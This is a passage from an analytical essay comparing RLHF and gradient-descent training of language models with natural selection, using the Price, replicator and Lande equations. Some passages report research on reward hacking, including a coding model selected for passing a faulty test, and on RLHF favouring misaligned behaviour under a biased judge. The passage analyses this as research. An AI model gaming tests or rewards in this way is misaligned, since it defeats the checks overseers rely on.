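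Another proposal is that the variety lies inside the network. According to *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), the random weights of a new network contain a huge pool of patterns, and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. This has some support. Nielson and Elton cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that training largely finds a good smaller network already present among the random weights, and later work in which researchers found such networks without changing any weights.

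But *On the Parallels* says that this cycle is "not iterative", because nothing creates new variation on top of what training has already built. By that description, gradient descent resembles the waves that leave only the harder rocks on a beach. RLHF starts from a pretrained network, so its pool would have to be whatever patterns pretraining left.

### Patterns inside the network

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such patterns might gain and lose influence. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions. In a cleaning robot, for example, this might be a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when rubbish is in view. A pattern has more influence if it changes the probabilities of actions more, or does so in more situations, and being selected means gaining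 influence.

They suggest measuring influence by removing the pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and calculating how far the probabilities of the model's actions move. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Suppose a model ends 80% of its answers with a summary, and only 50% once we remove a certain pattern. The pattern's influence is

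0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.22.

If training raises the 80% to 95%, and removing the pattern still lowers it to 50%, the pattern's influence has grown to 0.83, so training has selected it by Mallen and Shlegeris's definition.

In their account, selection works through behaviour. A pattern makes some action more likely, the action affects the reward, and the training step strengthens the circuits that favoured rewarded actions. Their principle that patterns spread by causing their own selection would explain almost nothing without a description of what causes what, so they draw a causal graph. In their example, a coding model receives one point for each test its program passes, plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and the reward model gives every program 5. A correct program passes nine tests and receives 14. A program written to pass every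 test, including the faulty one, receives 15, so the patterns that produced it gain influence while those that produced the correct program lose it.

The model combines success in training with what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which are everything else that makes a pattern likely, such as what the network learned in pretraining or how simple the pattern is. They think that many current AI models finish reinforcement learning without certain kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because the models never happened to try them. Natural selection likewise cannot favour a mutation that has not occurred.

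So patterns vary, succeed by gaining influence, and are carried forward in the weights, but they do not reproduce. A pattern that gains influence is like a tree growing rather than producing seedlings. Darden and Cain's definition allows this, because reinforcement is enough for them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) sets a stricter test for evolution inside a brain, requiring patterns of neural activity to replicate with variation and compete within one lifetime. The behavioural selection model does not meet this test, because nothing in it replicates.

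The patterns are also hard to count. Mallen and Shlegeris say that their ways of removing a pattern are only illustrative and may not pick out anything meaningful. A network with just ten removable parts has 1,023 combinations that could each be called a pattern. The influences of separate patterns also may not add up to their combined influence. Suppose either of two patterns is enough to keep summaries at 95%. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both brings summaries down to 50%, so together they have an influence of 0.83. On Daphne Major, by contrast, the numbers of large-beaked and small-beaked birds would add up to the population.

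This is only a weak criticism of the model as a way to predict what goals an AI will have. Mallen and Shlegeris say that describing an AI as having motivations is a way to predict its behaviour, and they don't claim that the network contains parts that correspond to motivations. They also list conditions under which the model would predict badly. One is that early steps in training may determine later ones. If training punishes a clumsy form of cheating early on, the AI may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. Another is that advanced AI systems may one day shape their successors deliberately and in detail.

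Mallen later wrote that the original article's most important omission was reflection. An AI might think about its own motivations and change them, and this could matter more than selection on behaviour. Mallen also expects culture to shape AI motivations, as it has shaped human ones. The original article gives the example of a memory store that every running copy of a model can read and write to. Notes in such a store could have real descendants, because one copy could rewrite another's notes and a researcher could trace the versions.

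### How the answer depends on the algorithm

Some training algorithms try out responses and others don't, and this difference matters more for the comparison with natural selection than the formulas the algorithms share. *DeepSeekMath* writes several of these algorithms in the same form. Each takes responses from some source, works out the change to the weights that would make each response more probable, and multiplies that change by a number. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) derives a similar result for another set of methods.

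*S-GRPO* (2026) treats imitation of a given answer as a special case of GRPO, with a group of one and a reward of 1. The derivation works only because it replaces the advantage with the raw reward. Under GRPO's usual formula, the reward of a lone response equals its group's average, so its advantage is zero. The shared formula therefore does not show that imitation involves selection.

Pretraining is instructive in Darden and Cain's sense, because the model does not try anything out. The text supplies the next token, and training makes that token more probable, even if the model had given it a one-in-a-million chance. In GRPO, a response with that probability would appear in about one in 125,000 groups of eight, and no reward could favour it directly until it did.

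Rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines a filter that chooses among existing variants with training that uses the survivors as templates. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes generating several responses to a prompt, keeping the highest-scoring ones, and training the model to imitate them. If the samples all come from the starting model, there is only one round of selection. Repeating the process with samples from the updated model makes it similar to Charbonneau's artificial bacteria, in which each new batch is modelled on the last survivors.

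Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. In its basic form the pairs stay fixed, so training never tests the responses that the updated model writes. How strongly a pair changes the model depends on how far training has already separated the two responses. By the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier on a pair's update starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.28 once the preferred response is 100 times as probable as at the start and the rejected one is a hundredth as probable. *LaViDa-R1* also describes an online version, which samples new responses and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.

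PPO and GRPO both test responses from the current model throughout training. PPO compares a response's reward with a forecast from an extra network, so even a single response can have an advantage. GRPO needs other responses to the same prompt for its comparison, which makes the competition more literal. The table uses the group with two correct responses out of eight and assumes that PPO's forecast is 0.3. For DPO, it assumes that each pair has one correct and one wrong response.

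| Method | Source of responses | Multiplier if correct | Multiplier if wrong | Tests what the updated model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text | 1 for whatever the text contains | Does not apply | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model | 1 | 0 | Only if repeated |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | +0.5 at the start | −0.5 at the start | No |
| PPO | The current model | +0.7 | −0.3 | Yes |
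| GRPO | The current model, in groups | +1.73 | −0.58 | Yes |

The differences affect how well training works. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same 73 problems, each of which the starting model solved only some of the time. On 300 new problems, the starting model scored 67.3%. One round of fine-tuning on correct samples left it at 66.9%, three rounds with fresh samples brought it to 70.1%, and GRPO brought it to 77.8%. Repeatedly sampling from the current model therefore accounts for some of GRPO's lead. The rest may come from learning from failures, but GRPO also renewed its samples 300 times instead of three, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

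*DeepSeekMath* comes closer to separating them by comparing GRPO with a version of fine-tuning that always samples from the current model. GRPO did better. The fine-tuning reinforced all correct answers equally and ignored wrong ones, while GRPO also made wrong answers less likely and could vary the size of each adjustment with the score. If learning from failures explains even part of this result, GRPO benefits from something that natural selection lacks, since finches that die don't alter the genes of those that survive.

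Chaudhry also ran GRPO with rewards set by a virtual coin toss, and accuracy fell to 47.7%. This was a single run, but the fall is what one would expect if random rewards are like lightning strikes, which can change a population without adapting it to anything.

GRPO's gains in these experiments came mostly from making rare successes common. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, Chaudhry's starting model solved 98% of them and the GRPO models solved about 96%. *DeepSeekMath* likewise found that reinforcement learning made correct answers more consistent without widening the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, training here explains why one kind of solution spread, as selection can even in a marginal case, but not where that solution came from. Both experiments were small by current standards, and longer training might still build new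 solutions from ones that earlier steps had made common.

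## Comparing the equations: how RLHF changes the odds of each response

Biologists mainly use two equations to describe selection, the Price equation and the replicator equation. Both concern how common each type is in a population, so one can apply them to the probabilities of responses even though responses do not reproduce.

### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970. Suppose that each type in a population makes up a share q of it and has a trait value z, and that later the share is q′ and the value z′. With Σ meaning "add up over all the types", the average trait value changes by

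Σ q′z′ − Σ qz.

Subtracting Σ q′z and adding it back leaves the total unchanged, and the terms then fall into two groups:

change in the average = Σ (q′ − q) z + Σ q′ (z′ − z).

The first sum is the part of the change that comes from types becoming more or less common, and the second is the part that comes from the types themselves changing. On Daphne Major, deaths in the 1977 drought raised the average beak size by 0.7 mm (the first sum), and imperfect inheritance then lowered it by 0.2 mm (the second). For the folk tale with versions of 300 and 900 words, the first retelling lowered the average from 600 words to 550. That drop belongs entirely to the second sum, because neither version became more common.

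The first sum equals the covariance between relative fitness, w = q′/q, and the trait. This covariance measures how much the two vary together. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, rewrites it as the trait's variance times a slope, which is how much fitness rises per unit of the trait.

We can check this with the imaginary finches by counting a large beak as 1 and a small one as 0. When half the birds have large beaks, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The share of large beaks goes from 50% to 75% and the share of small ones from 50% to 25%, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5 and the slope is 1. Slope times variance is 0.25, which matches the rise of 25 percentage points in large beaks. If all the birds had large beaks, the variance would be zero and no drought could change the average in this way.

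### The replicator equation

The Price equation describes a change that has already happened. To predict one, biologists often use the replicator equation. In its step-by-step form it is

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness.

In the first imaginary drought, 60% of large-beaked finches and 20% of small-beaked ones survive, so average survival is 40%. The new share of large beaks is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 75%. In the second drought, average survival is 50%, and the share becomes 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90%.

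For a population that changes continuously, fitness is a growth rate. The growth rate of a type's share is the growth rate of its numbers minus that of the whole population, and the whole population grows at the average rate. Therefore

rate of change of a share = share × (fitness − average fitness).

Matthen and Ariew's two funds grow at 6% and 2%. When the funds hold equal amounts, the average growth rate is 4%, so the faster fund's share of the money rises at 0.5 × (6% − 4%) = 1 percentage point a year.

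The average fitness term is the same for every type, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The ratio between two types therefore changes only if their fitnesses differ, however much the rest of the population changes. This is the most useful prediction for judging RLHF.

### The ideal result of RLHF

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia in one word. Before RLHF, it answers Sydney with probability 0.90, Melbourne with probability 0.09 and Canberra with probability 0.01. The reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the wrong answers. RLHF with a KL penalty trains the model to maximise the average of reward minus penalty, where the penalty is β × ln(new probability / starting probability).

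At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise this average, which is true only if reward minus penalty is the same for all three answers. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 0.2, exp(1 / 0.2) is about 148, while exp(0) is 1. Multiplying the original probabilities by these factors gives 0.90 for Sydney, 0.09 for Melbourne and 1.48 for Canberra. Dividing each by their total of 2.47 gives 0.364, 0.036 and 0.600. Canberra goes from 1% to 60%, and Sydney is still ten times as likely as Melbourne. As a check, reward minus penalty is 0.18 for each of the three answers.

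This formula has exactly the form of one round of selection. A Canberra answer in effect leaves 148 offspring for every one that a wrong answer leaves. A smaller β makes selection stronger. With β = 1, Canberra would reach only 2.7%, and with β = 0.1 it would reach 99.6%. Rewards, unlike numbers of offspring, have no natural zero, but this doesn't affect the result, because adding 10 to every reward multiplies every exp(reward / β) by the same amount, which cancels. So exp(reward / β) corresponds to a number of offspring, and the reward itself corresponds to a growth rate.

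Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the starting model supplies the initial probabilities, and exp(reward / β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

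The two interpretations are compatible because selection and Bayesian updating have the same form. Suppose a doctor considers two diagnoses equally likely, and a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with one disease and 20% of patients with the other. After seeing the symptom, the doctor should give the first diagnosis a probability of 75%. A second, independent symptom with the same frequencies raises it to 90%. These are the same numbers as in the example of the finches and the two droughts. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches the population before selection to the initial probabilities, fitness to the evidence, and average fitness to the rescaling. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes updating as natural selection "without variation", because no new hypotheses appear.

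Nothing reproduces when a doctor revises a diagnosis, so a process can match the replicator equation exactly without being natural selection. A filter could produce the ideal result of RLHF without training the model. If the starting model gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them are Canberra, the filter keeps all 100 and randomly keeps one in 148 of the 9,900 wrong answers. About 67 wrong answers remain, so 60% of the remaining answers are Canberra. Korbak and colleagues list filtering as one way to sample from such a target distribution. They treat choosing the target and finding a way to reach it as separate problems, and the formula describes only the target.

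Korbak and colleagues also argue that the penalty matters more than the reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Methods that aim at a similar target without reinforcement learning, however, work well. They admit that their account is preliminary and leaves some regularities in RLHF experiments unexplained.

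The penalty also has a counterpart in biology, negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type becomes less fit as it becomes more common. This happens, for example, when predators learn to look for whichever colour of prey is most common. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an equation like the replicator equation for this objective, in which an answer's fitness is its reward minus its penalty. Canberra's fitness therefore starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes more common, while the fitness of the wrong answers rises from 0, until both reach 0.18 and selection stops.

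### What the policy gradient does instead

Real training approaches its target by small steps, and the usual steps do not follow the replicator equation. The reason lies in how a model produces probabilities. The network calculates a number called a logit for each answer, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

probability = exp(logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all answers.

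Ordinary gradient descent on the weights, applied to reward, is called the policy gradient. In the simplest case each logit is a separate adjustable number, and there is no KL penalty. By calculus, raising an answer's logit slightly raises the average reward in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

The policy gradient changes each logit at this rate. The average reward is 0.01, so the logits for Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra change at the following rates per unit of training time:

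- Sydney: 0.90 × (−0.01) = −0.0090
- Melbourne: 0.09 × (−0.01) = −0.0009
- Canberra: 0.01 × 0.99 = +0.0099

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Each response's probability therefore changes at a rate equal to that probability multiplied by the difference between its logit's rate of change and the average rate across all responses. This average, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.0081. Melbourne's logit is falling, but more slowly than the average, so Melbourne becomes more likely.

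| | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rate of change, replicator equation | −0.0090 | −0.0009 | +0.0099 |
| Rate of change, policy gradient | −0.00083 | +0.00065 | +0.00018 |
| Probability when Canberra reaches 0.60, replicator equation | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Probability when Canberra reaches 0.60, policy gradient | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

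Under the policy gradient, Canberra gains 55 times more slowly than the replicator equation predicts, and at first Melbourne gains more than Canberra, even though it is the wrong answer. Melbourne climbs to about 20% before it starts to fall. Canberra reaches 60% after 5 units of time under the replicator equation and after about 60 units under the policy gradient.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the difference to one extra factor. Under the replicator equation, each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The policy gradient multiplies this rate by the answer's current probability, so it changes the logits of common answers much faster than those of rare answers with the same reward. Sydney's logit falls ten times as fast as Melbourne's only because Sydney is ten times as common.

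The extra factor matters most when conditions change. On Daphne Major, small beaks became an advantage again in 1985–86, and a small-beaked bird could benefit fully no matter how rare such birds had become. But when rewards change to favour a response that training has made rare, further training raises its probability only weakly. Hennes and colleagues tested this with rock-paper-scissors, changing the payoffs twice during play. A method based on the replicator equation got closer to the best strategy in every phase, while the policy gradient stopped improving.

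The policy gradient also changes the ratio between equally good answers. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that if two options tie for the highest reward, the policy gradient makes the more common one pull further ahead. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong answer has 0.7. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, the ratio between the correct answers is still 2 to 1 under the replicator equation, but about 14 to 1 under the policy gradient.

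These differences affect speed and proportions, but Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that the policy gradient eventually eliminates every option with less than the highest reward, as the replicator equation does. This makes some conclusions from evolutionary models of RLHF fairly safe. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, models RLHF as a game under replicator dynamics and finds that it leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but favours misaligned behaviour if the human judge is biased. That result depends on which behaviour gets more reward, so the extra factor would probably not overturn it.

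In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to GRPO with an unreliable checker. They write that GRPO "is like a *natural selection*", although their equation has an extra factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a wrong response. They predict that training succeeds if the checker passes a larger proportion of correct responses than of wrong ones, and makes the model worse if it does the reverse. So a checker that passes 60% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones should only slow training down, whereas one that passes 70% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones should ruin the model. When they trained a small model to write Python, accuracy rose on one side of this threshold and fell on the other, as predicted. But almost any method that favours higher-scoring responses would have the same threshold, so the experiments are weak evidence that GRPO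 works like natural selection in particular.

GRPO recovers some of the lost speed by dividing by the standard deviation, which makes each step about ten times as large when 1% of responses are correct. But this scales all the responses to a prompt equally, so Melbourne would still become more likely.

### Restoring the replicator equation

The natural gradient removes the discrepancy. Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the adjustable numbers move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, which cancels the extra factor. The logits for Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra then change at rates of −0.01, −0.01 and +0.99. The average of these rates, weighted by probability, is zero, so multiplying each by its answer's probability gives the rates at which the probabilities change, which are −0.0090, −0.0009 and +0.0099. Harper points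 out that this is the replicator equation, as do Barzdukas and colleagues.

If training followed this rule with no KL penalty, stopping after 1/β units of time would give exactly the ideal result of training with the penalty. For β = 0.2 that is 5 units, which is how long Canberra took to reach 60%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice, too, a KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

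Some simple kinds of learning need no correction. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a rule in which a learner tries an action and, if it is rewarded, moves the same fraction of every other action's probability to it. Suppose the model learned this way and shifted a small fraction, s, of the other answers' probability to Canberra whenever it gave that answer. It answers Canberra 1% of the time, and the other answers hold 99% of the probability, so on average Canberra gains 0.01 × 0.99 × s = 0.0099s. Melbourne loses 0.0009s and Sydney 0.009s. These are the replicator equation's rates multiplied by s. Börgers and Sarin showed that with small enough steps the learner follows that equation, even if the learner is a single pigeon and nothing reproduces.

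The ordinary policy gradient is less noisy when estimated from samples, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer it. The model answers Canberra only once in 100 tries. For that answer's logit to rise at an average rate of 0.99, each appearance has to be weighted by 100, so a few lucky samples can have a huge effect. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weighting cancels out of the ordinary policy gradient.

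*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) treats the replicator equation as an idealised model of training, chosen because it is easy to analyse. Hennes and colleagues' method differs from the policy gradient by one line of code, and the responses have no offspring under either method. If RLHF were natural selection only when it followed the replicator equation, that line would determine whether it was natural selection, which is hard to believe.

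### What a shared network adds

So far each response has had its own logit, but in a language model the same weights produce the logits for every prompt. A training step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to prompts not used in training. If the responses to each prompt formed a separate population, reward on one prompt would not affect the responses to another.

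Barzdukas and colleagues first trained a small model on examples from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused to answer if they were labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The trained model introduced itself as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran GRPO using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on the same questions labelled B.

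In another version, the two characters had no names, but one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Only the one reasoning in Chinese answered questions labelled B correctly. Reward on those questions raised the use of Chinese on questions labelled A from 40% to 95%, although language was not a criterion for reward.

Animal breeders know a similar effect, in which selecting for one trait changes others because a gene often influences several. The experiment also suggests treating the characters, rather than the individual responses, as the types. Alice earned more reward than Bob on the training questions and became dominant, roughly as an equation for two competing types would predict. But the researchers had deliberately built the model as a mixture of two characters. A model built differently may have no such clear types, and then it isn't obvious which shares to put into the equation.

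### Using up variation

Selection uses up the variation it depends on. By Li's theorem, the rule behind the two funds, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. For rewards of 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is now the share of correct answers. It is 0.25 when half the answers are correct and less than 0.01 when 99% are. Mutation keeps supplying organisms with new variation, but the basic replicator equation has no mutation, so a type with zero share stays at zero.

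Researchers who train language models usually measure variety by entropy, which is the sum of −p ln p over the possible choices. It is zero if the model always makes the same choice, and 1.10 if it chooses equally among three. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in many training runs, and that performance then levelled off. Their results fitted the formula

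performance = −a × exp(entropy) + b,

where a and b are constants for a given set-up. The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of options the model is still seriously considering. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, a model choosing equally among three options would score 0.3, one choosing between two would score 0.4, and one with no variety left would score 0.5 and could improve no further.

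The fall in entropy follows from how training changes the logits. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) sets out the approximation in steps, beginning with

change in entropy ≈ −covariance of (ln probability, change in logit).

When the logits that rise belong mainly to choices that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, but entropy rises when they belong to rare choices. In the Canberra example, training rewards a rare answer, so entropy rises from 0.36 at the start to 0.79 in the ideal result of RLHF. Variety disappears only as Canberra comes to dominate, and with β = 0.1 the entropy ends at 0.03. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs, which suggests that training mainly reinforced what the models already tended to do.

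Training can also remove variety that selection would not. Under the replicator equation, two equally good types in a large population coexist indefinitely, but the policy gradient favours the more common of two equally good answers. Small biological populations do lose such variety through drift, but drift favours neither type on average.

To slow the loss of entropy, Cui and colleagues restricted the updates with the highest covariance. They report in their summary, verl's *Recipe* (2025), that one version kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2.

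Later results cast doubt on a lawlike link between entropy and performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that those preserving more entropy did not consistently perform better. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. In a long training run, accuracy under one of Cui and colleagues' remedies fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The derivation also has limits. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a simple version only by assuming that a step for one choice does not affect the others, which may not hold in a shared network.

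Li's theorem has no such exceptions, because it concerns variance in fitness itself and follows from the replicator equation. Entropy also depends on differences that don't affect reward, such as whether an answer begins with "So" or "Well". A model can lose all of that variety without losing any ability to improve.

### Whether the Price equation is empty

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued that the Price equation cannot explain or predict anything by itself, because it is an identity. The derivation above used only addition and subtraction, so the equation holds for any two lists of numbers, whatever produced them.

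Suppose RLHF raises the probability of the answer "Canberra" from 1% to 60% by rewarding the model whenever it gives that answer. The average reward rises by 0.59, and all of this increase falls in the Price equation's first sum, the one for selection. Now suppose the model instead goes from 1% to 60% by learning to imitate a contractor who wrote "Canberra". The equation gives the same result, so it cannot distinguish selection from instruction, in which the model copies a template and doesn't have to try anything out.

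The replicator equation is equally empty if we can define "fitness" as whatever makes the equation hold. For example, the policy gradient follows it exactly if we define an answer's fitness as its probability times its advantage (here, reward minus average reward). Sydney and Melbourne would then differ tenfold in fitness despite having the same reward.

Frank accepts that the Price equation is "simply notational" and values it for revealing a structure that many methods share. That is a good reason to use the equation, but a shared notation doesn't make two processes the same. A better reply to van Veelen is that the equations have content once fitness is defined independently of the outcome. If fitness is reward, the replicator equation predicts that Sydney will stay ten times as likely as Melbourne. Under the policy gradient that ratio changes, so the equation made a prediction that could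 fail.

Applying the Price equation also requires knowing enough about the process to decide which later item corresponds to which earlier one. In the bakery example, the rise in machine kneading belongs to the first sum if new mechanised bakeries replaced the others, and to the second if existing bakers bought machines.

In RLHF, how much of the improvement counts as selection depends entirely on what we treat as the items. If the items are possible responses, each keeps its text and its reward while its probability changes, so all of the improvement counts as selection. If the only item is the set of weights, its share is 100% both before and after the step, so none of the improvement does. Frank extends the equation to a single set of weights by replacing the variance among items with other mathematical quantities, but this leaves no population whose members could differ in success.

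## Comparing the equations: how gradient steps change the weights

The Price and replicator equations describe how the make-up of a population changes, but gradient descent adjusts one set of weights. In the 1970s, the geneticist Russell Lande introduced an equation that looks much more like gradient descent, because it describes an average trait climbing a slope.

### Lande's equation and a gradient step

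For a single trait, Lande's equation is

change in the average trait = variance of the trait × slope of log fitness,

where the slope is how much the natural logarithm of fitness rises per unit of the trait. If beak size has a variance of 0.5 mm² and log fitness rises by 0.4 per millimetre, the average beak grows by 0.2 mm in a generation. A gradient step for a single weight is

change in the weight = step size × slope of the reward.

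A gradient step changes the weight by the step size times the slope of the reward, so a step size of 0.5 and a slope of 0.4 raise it by 0.2. In the equation for natural selection, variance corresponds to the step size, and log fitness corresponds to the reward.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives Lande's equation from the Price equation in a few lines. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the Price equation's second sum is zero. If the population also varies little enough that fitness is roughly linear across it, the first sum equals the variance times the slope. Because it depends on these assumptions, Lande's equation can be wrong about a real population, unlike the Price equation.

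With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. Suppose beak depth and beak length each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Log fitness rises by 0.2 per unit of depth and doesn't depend on length. Depth then increases by 0.2, and length increases by 0.1 because deep beaks tend to be long. Ordinary gradient descent would not change length, so it matches selection only when the traits vary equally and independently.

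Vanchurin treats the covariance matrix as a measure of distance, so evolution takes gradient steps through a curved space. In this comparison, genes correspond to a network's weights, and an organism's traits correspond to the activity of the network's neurons. Vanchurin also describes a family of learning rules, including stochastic gradient descent and the natural gradient, which differ in how distance depends on noise in the gradients. Biologists would have to measure that noise to find out which rule evolution resembles, and Vanchurin says nobody has done so directly.

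### Frank's law and the shrinking population

Frank combines Lande's equation and many training methods in what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

The force is usually a slope, and the metric determines how far a given slope moves each trait or weight. Bias is any other systematic change, and noise is random change.

Frank derives the law from the Price equation. Its first sum becomes metric times force, with the covariance matrix as the metric, and its second sum becomes the bias. Frank then adds the noise term.

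| Process | Metric | Force | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of the traits | Slope of fitness | Changes between parent and offspring |
| Gradient descent | The same step size in every direction | Slope of the reward | None |
| Newton's method | Larger steps where the slope changes slowly | Slope of the reward | None |
| Adam | Smaller steps where recent slopes were large or noisy | Slope of the reward | Momentum from earlier steps |

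(Newton's method is a classic way of finding a maximum. Adam is a very widely used version of gradient descent.)

To get from the top row to the others, Frank shrinks the population around its average to a single point. The slope of fitness across the population then becomes the slope at that point, which is what gradient descent calculates, but the covariance shrinks to zero. With a slope of 2, a population with a variance of 0.01 moves by 0.02, one with a variance of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002, and one with no variance doesn't move. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 still moves by 0.02, because the developer chose the step size, which doesn't depend on any variation.

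Frank openly says that when there is no population, some other measure of the surface's geometry replaces the covariance matrix. He considers this legitimate because "a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix". That is true mathematically, but the processes the two rows describe differ at this point. Selection stops when there are no differences left to select, while the formula still produces a change only because someone has replaced the covariance matrix with another measure.

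Frank also argues that the metric, force, bias and noise are enough to calculate the change in the average, so other details about the population don't matter. This is true for one step but not for later steps. Suppose fitness is 0.5 + 0.5 × trait, and offspring copy their parents exactly. In population A, half the members have a trait value of 0 and half have a value of 2. In population B, 80% have a value of 0.5 and 20% have a value of 3. Both populations have an average and a variance of 1.

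| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average after one generation | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance after one generation | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Average after two generations | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The second step is twice as large in B as in A because selection has changed the composition of the two populations differently. A single set of weights has no population composition, so something else must determine its next metric.

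Selection may not need a population, as Arthur argues with the example of a lock that keeps its correct letters. By the same reasoning, a single network could undergo selection if it changed at random and tended to keep the improvements. Gradient descent follows the same average path as a method that works this way, although it doesn't try out changes itself.

### Random changes that add up to a gradient step

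Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a method that never calculates a slope. It adds a small random number to every weight of a network and measures the error again. If the error has not risen, the change stays. If it has risen, the change stays with probability

exp(−strictness × rise in error),

and otherwise the network returns to its previous weights.

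Suppose a network has one weight, and raising it increases the error at a rate of 2. The method tries +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and the strictness is 10. It always keeps −0.01, which lowers the error. A change of +0.01 raises the error by 0.02, so the method keeps it with probability exp(−10 × 0.02), or about 82%. The average change in the weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.01, or about −0.0009.

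Whitelam and colleagues prove that as the random changes become very small, the average over many runs follows gradient descent with a step size of

strictness × variance of the random changes / 2.

In the example, this is 10 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.0005, which gives a gradient step of −0.001. The true average is 91% of that step, or 99% with random changes of 0.001.

One test of the result trained a network with 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine wave, keeping only random changes that didn't raise the error. The average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network gradient descent produced, although individual runs were scattered around it. In another test, with finite strictness, single runs looked little like gradient descent. The correspondence fails if the random changes are too large, and it does not extend to more complicated methods where several networks exchange information.

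In each run, the network competes with a changed version of itself. This kind of method fits Arthur's conditions well, and one could even call the two networks a population of two, a parent and its offspring. The runs do not compete with each other, since a run that goes badly counts as much in the average as one that goes well. Whitelam and colleagues point out that the method needs no population.

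The two methods produce the same results by different means, so gradient descent need not be selection. The proof adapts a result from the 1990s about particles. A particle that drifts through a liquid under some force follows the same equation, and nobody thinks it is evolving.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) reach a similar result from population genetics. They start from a model by John Gillespie and Allen Orr, in which a well-adapted population meets a new environment. Mutations are rare and selection is strong, so each mutation has time to spread before another appears. The corresponding algorithm separately tests a number of random changes to a network and adopts the best.

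If the changes are very small and the number of tries grows without limit, the adopted change provably approaches the gradient step. For example, if someone on a smooth hillside chooses the best of four random directions, it is on average 36° away from straight uphill. With 20 directions, the best is about 9° away.

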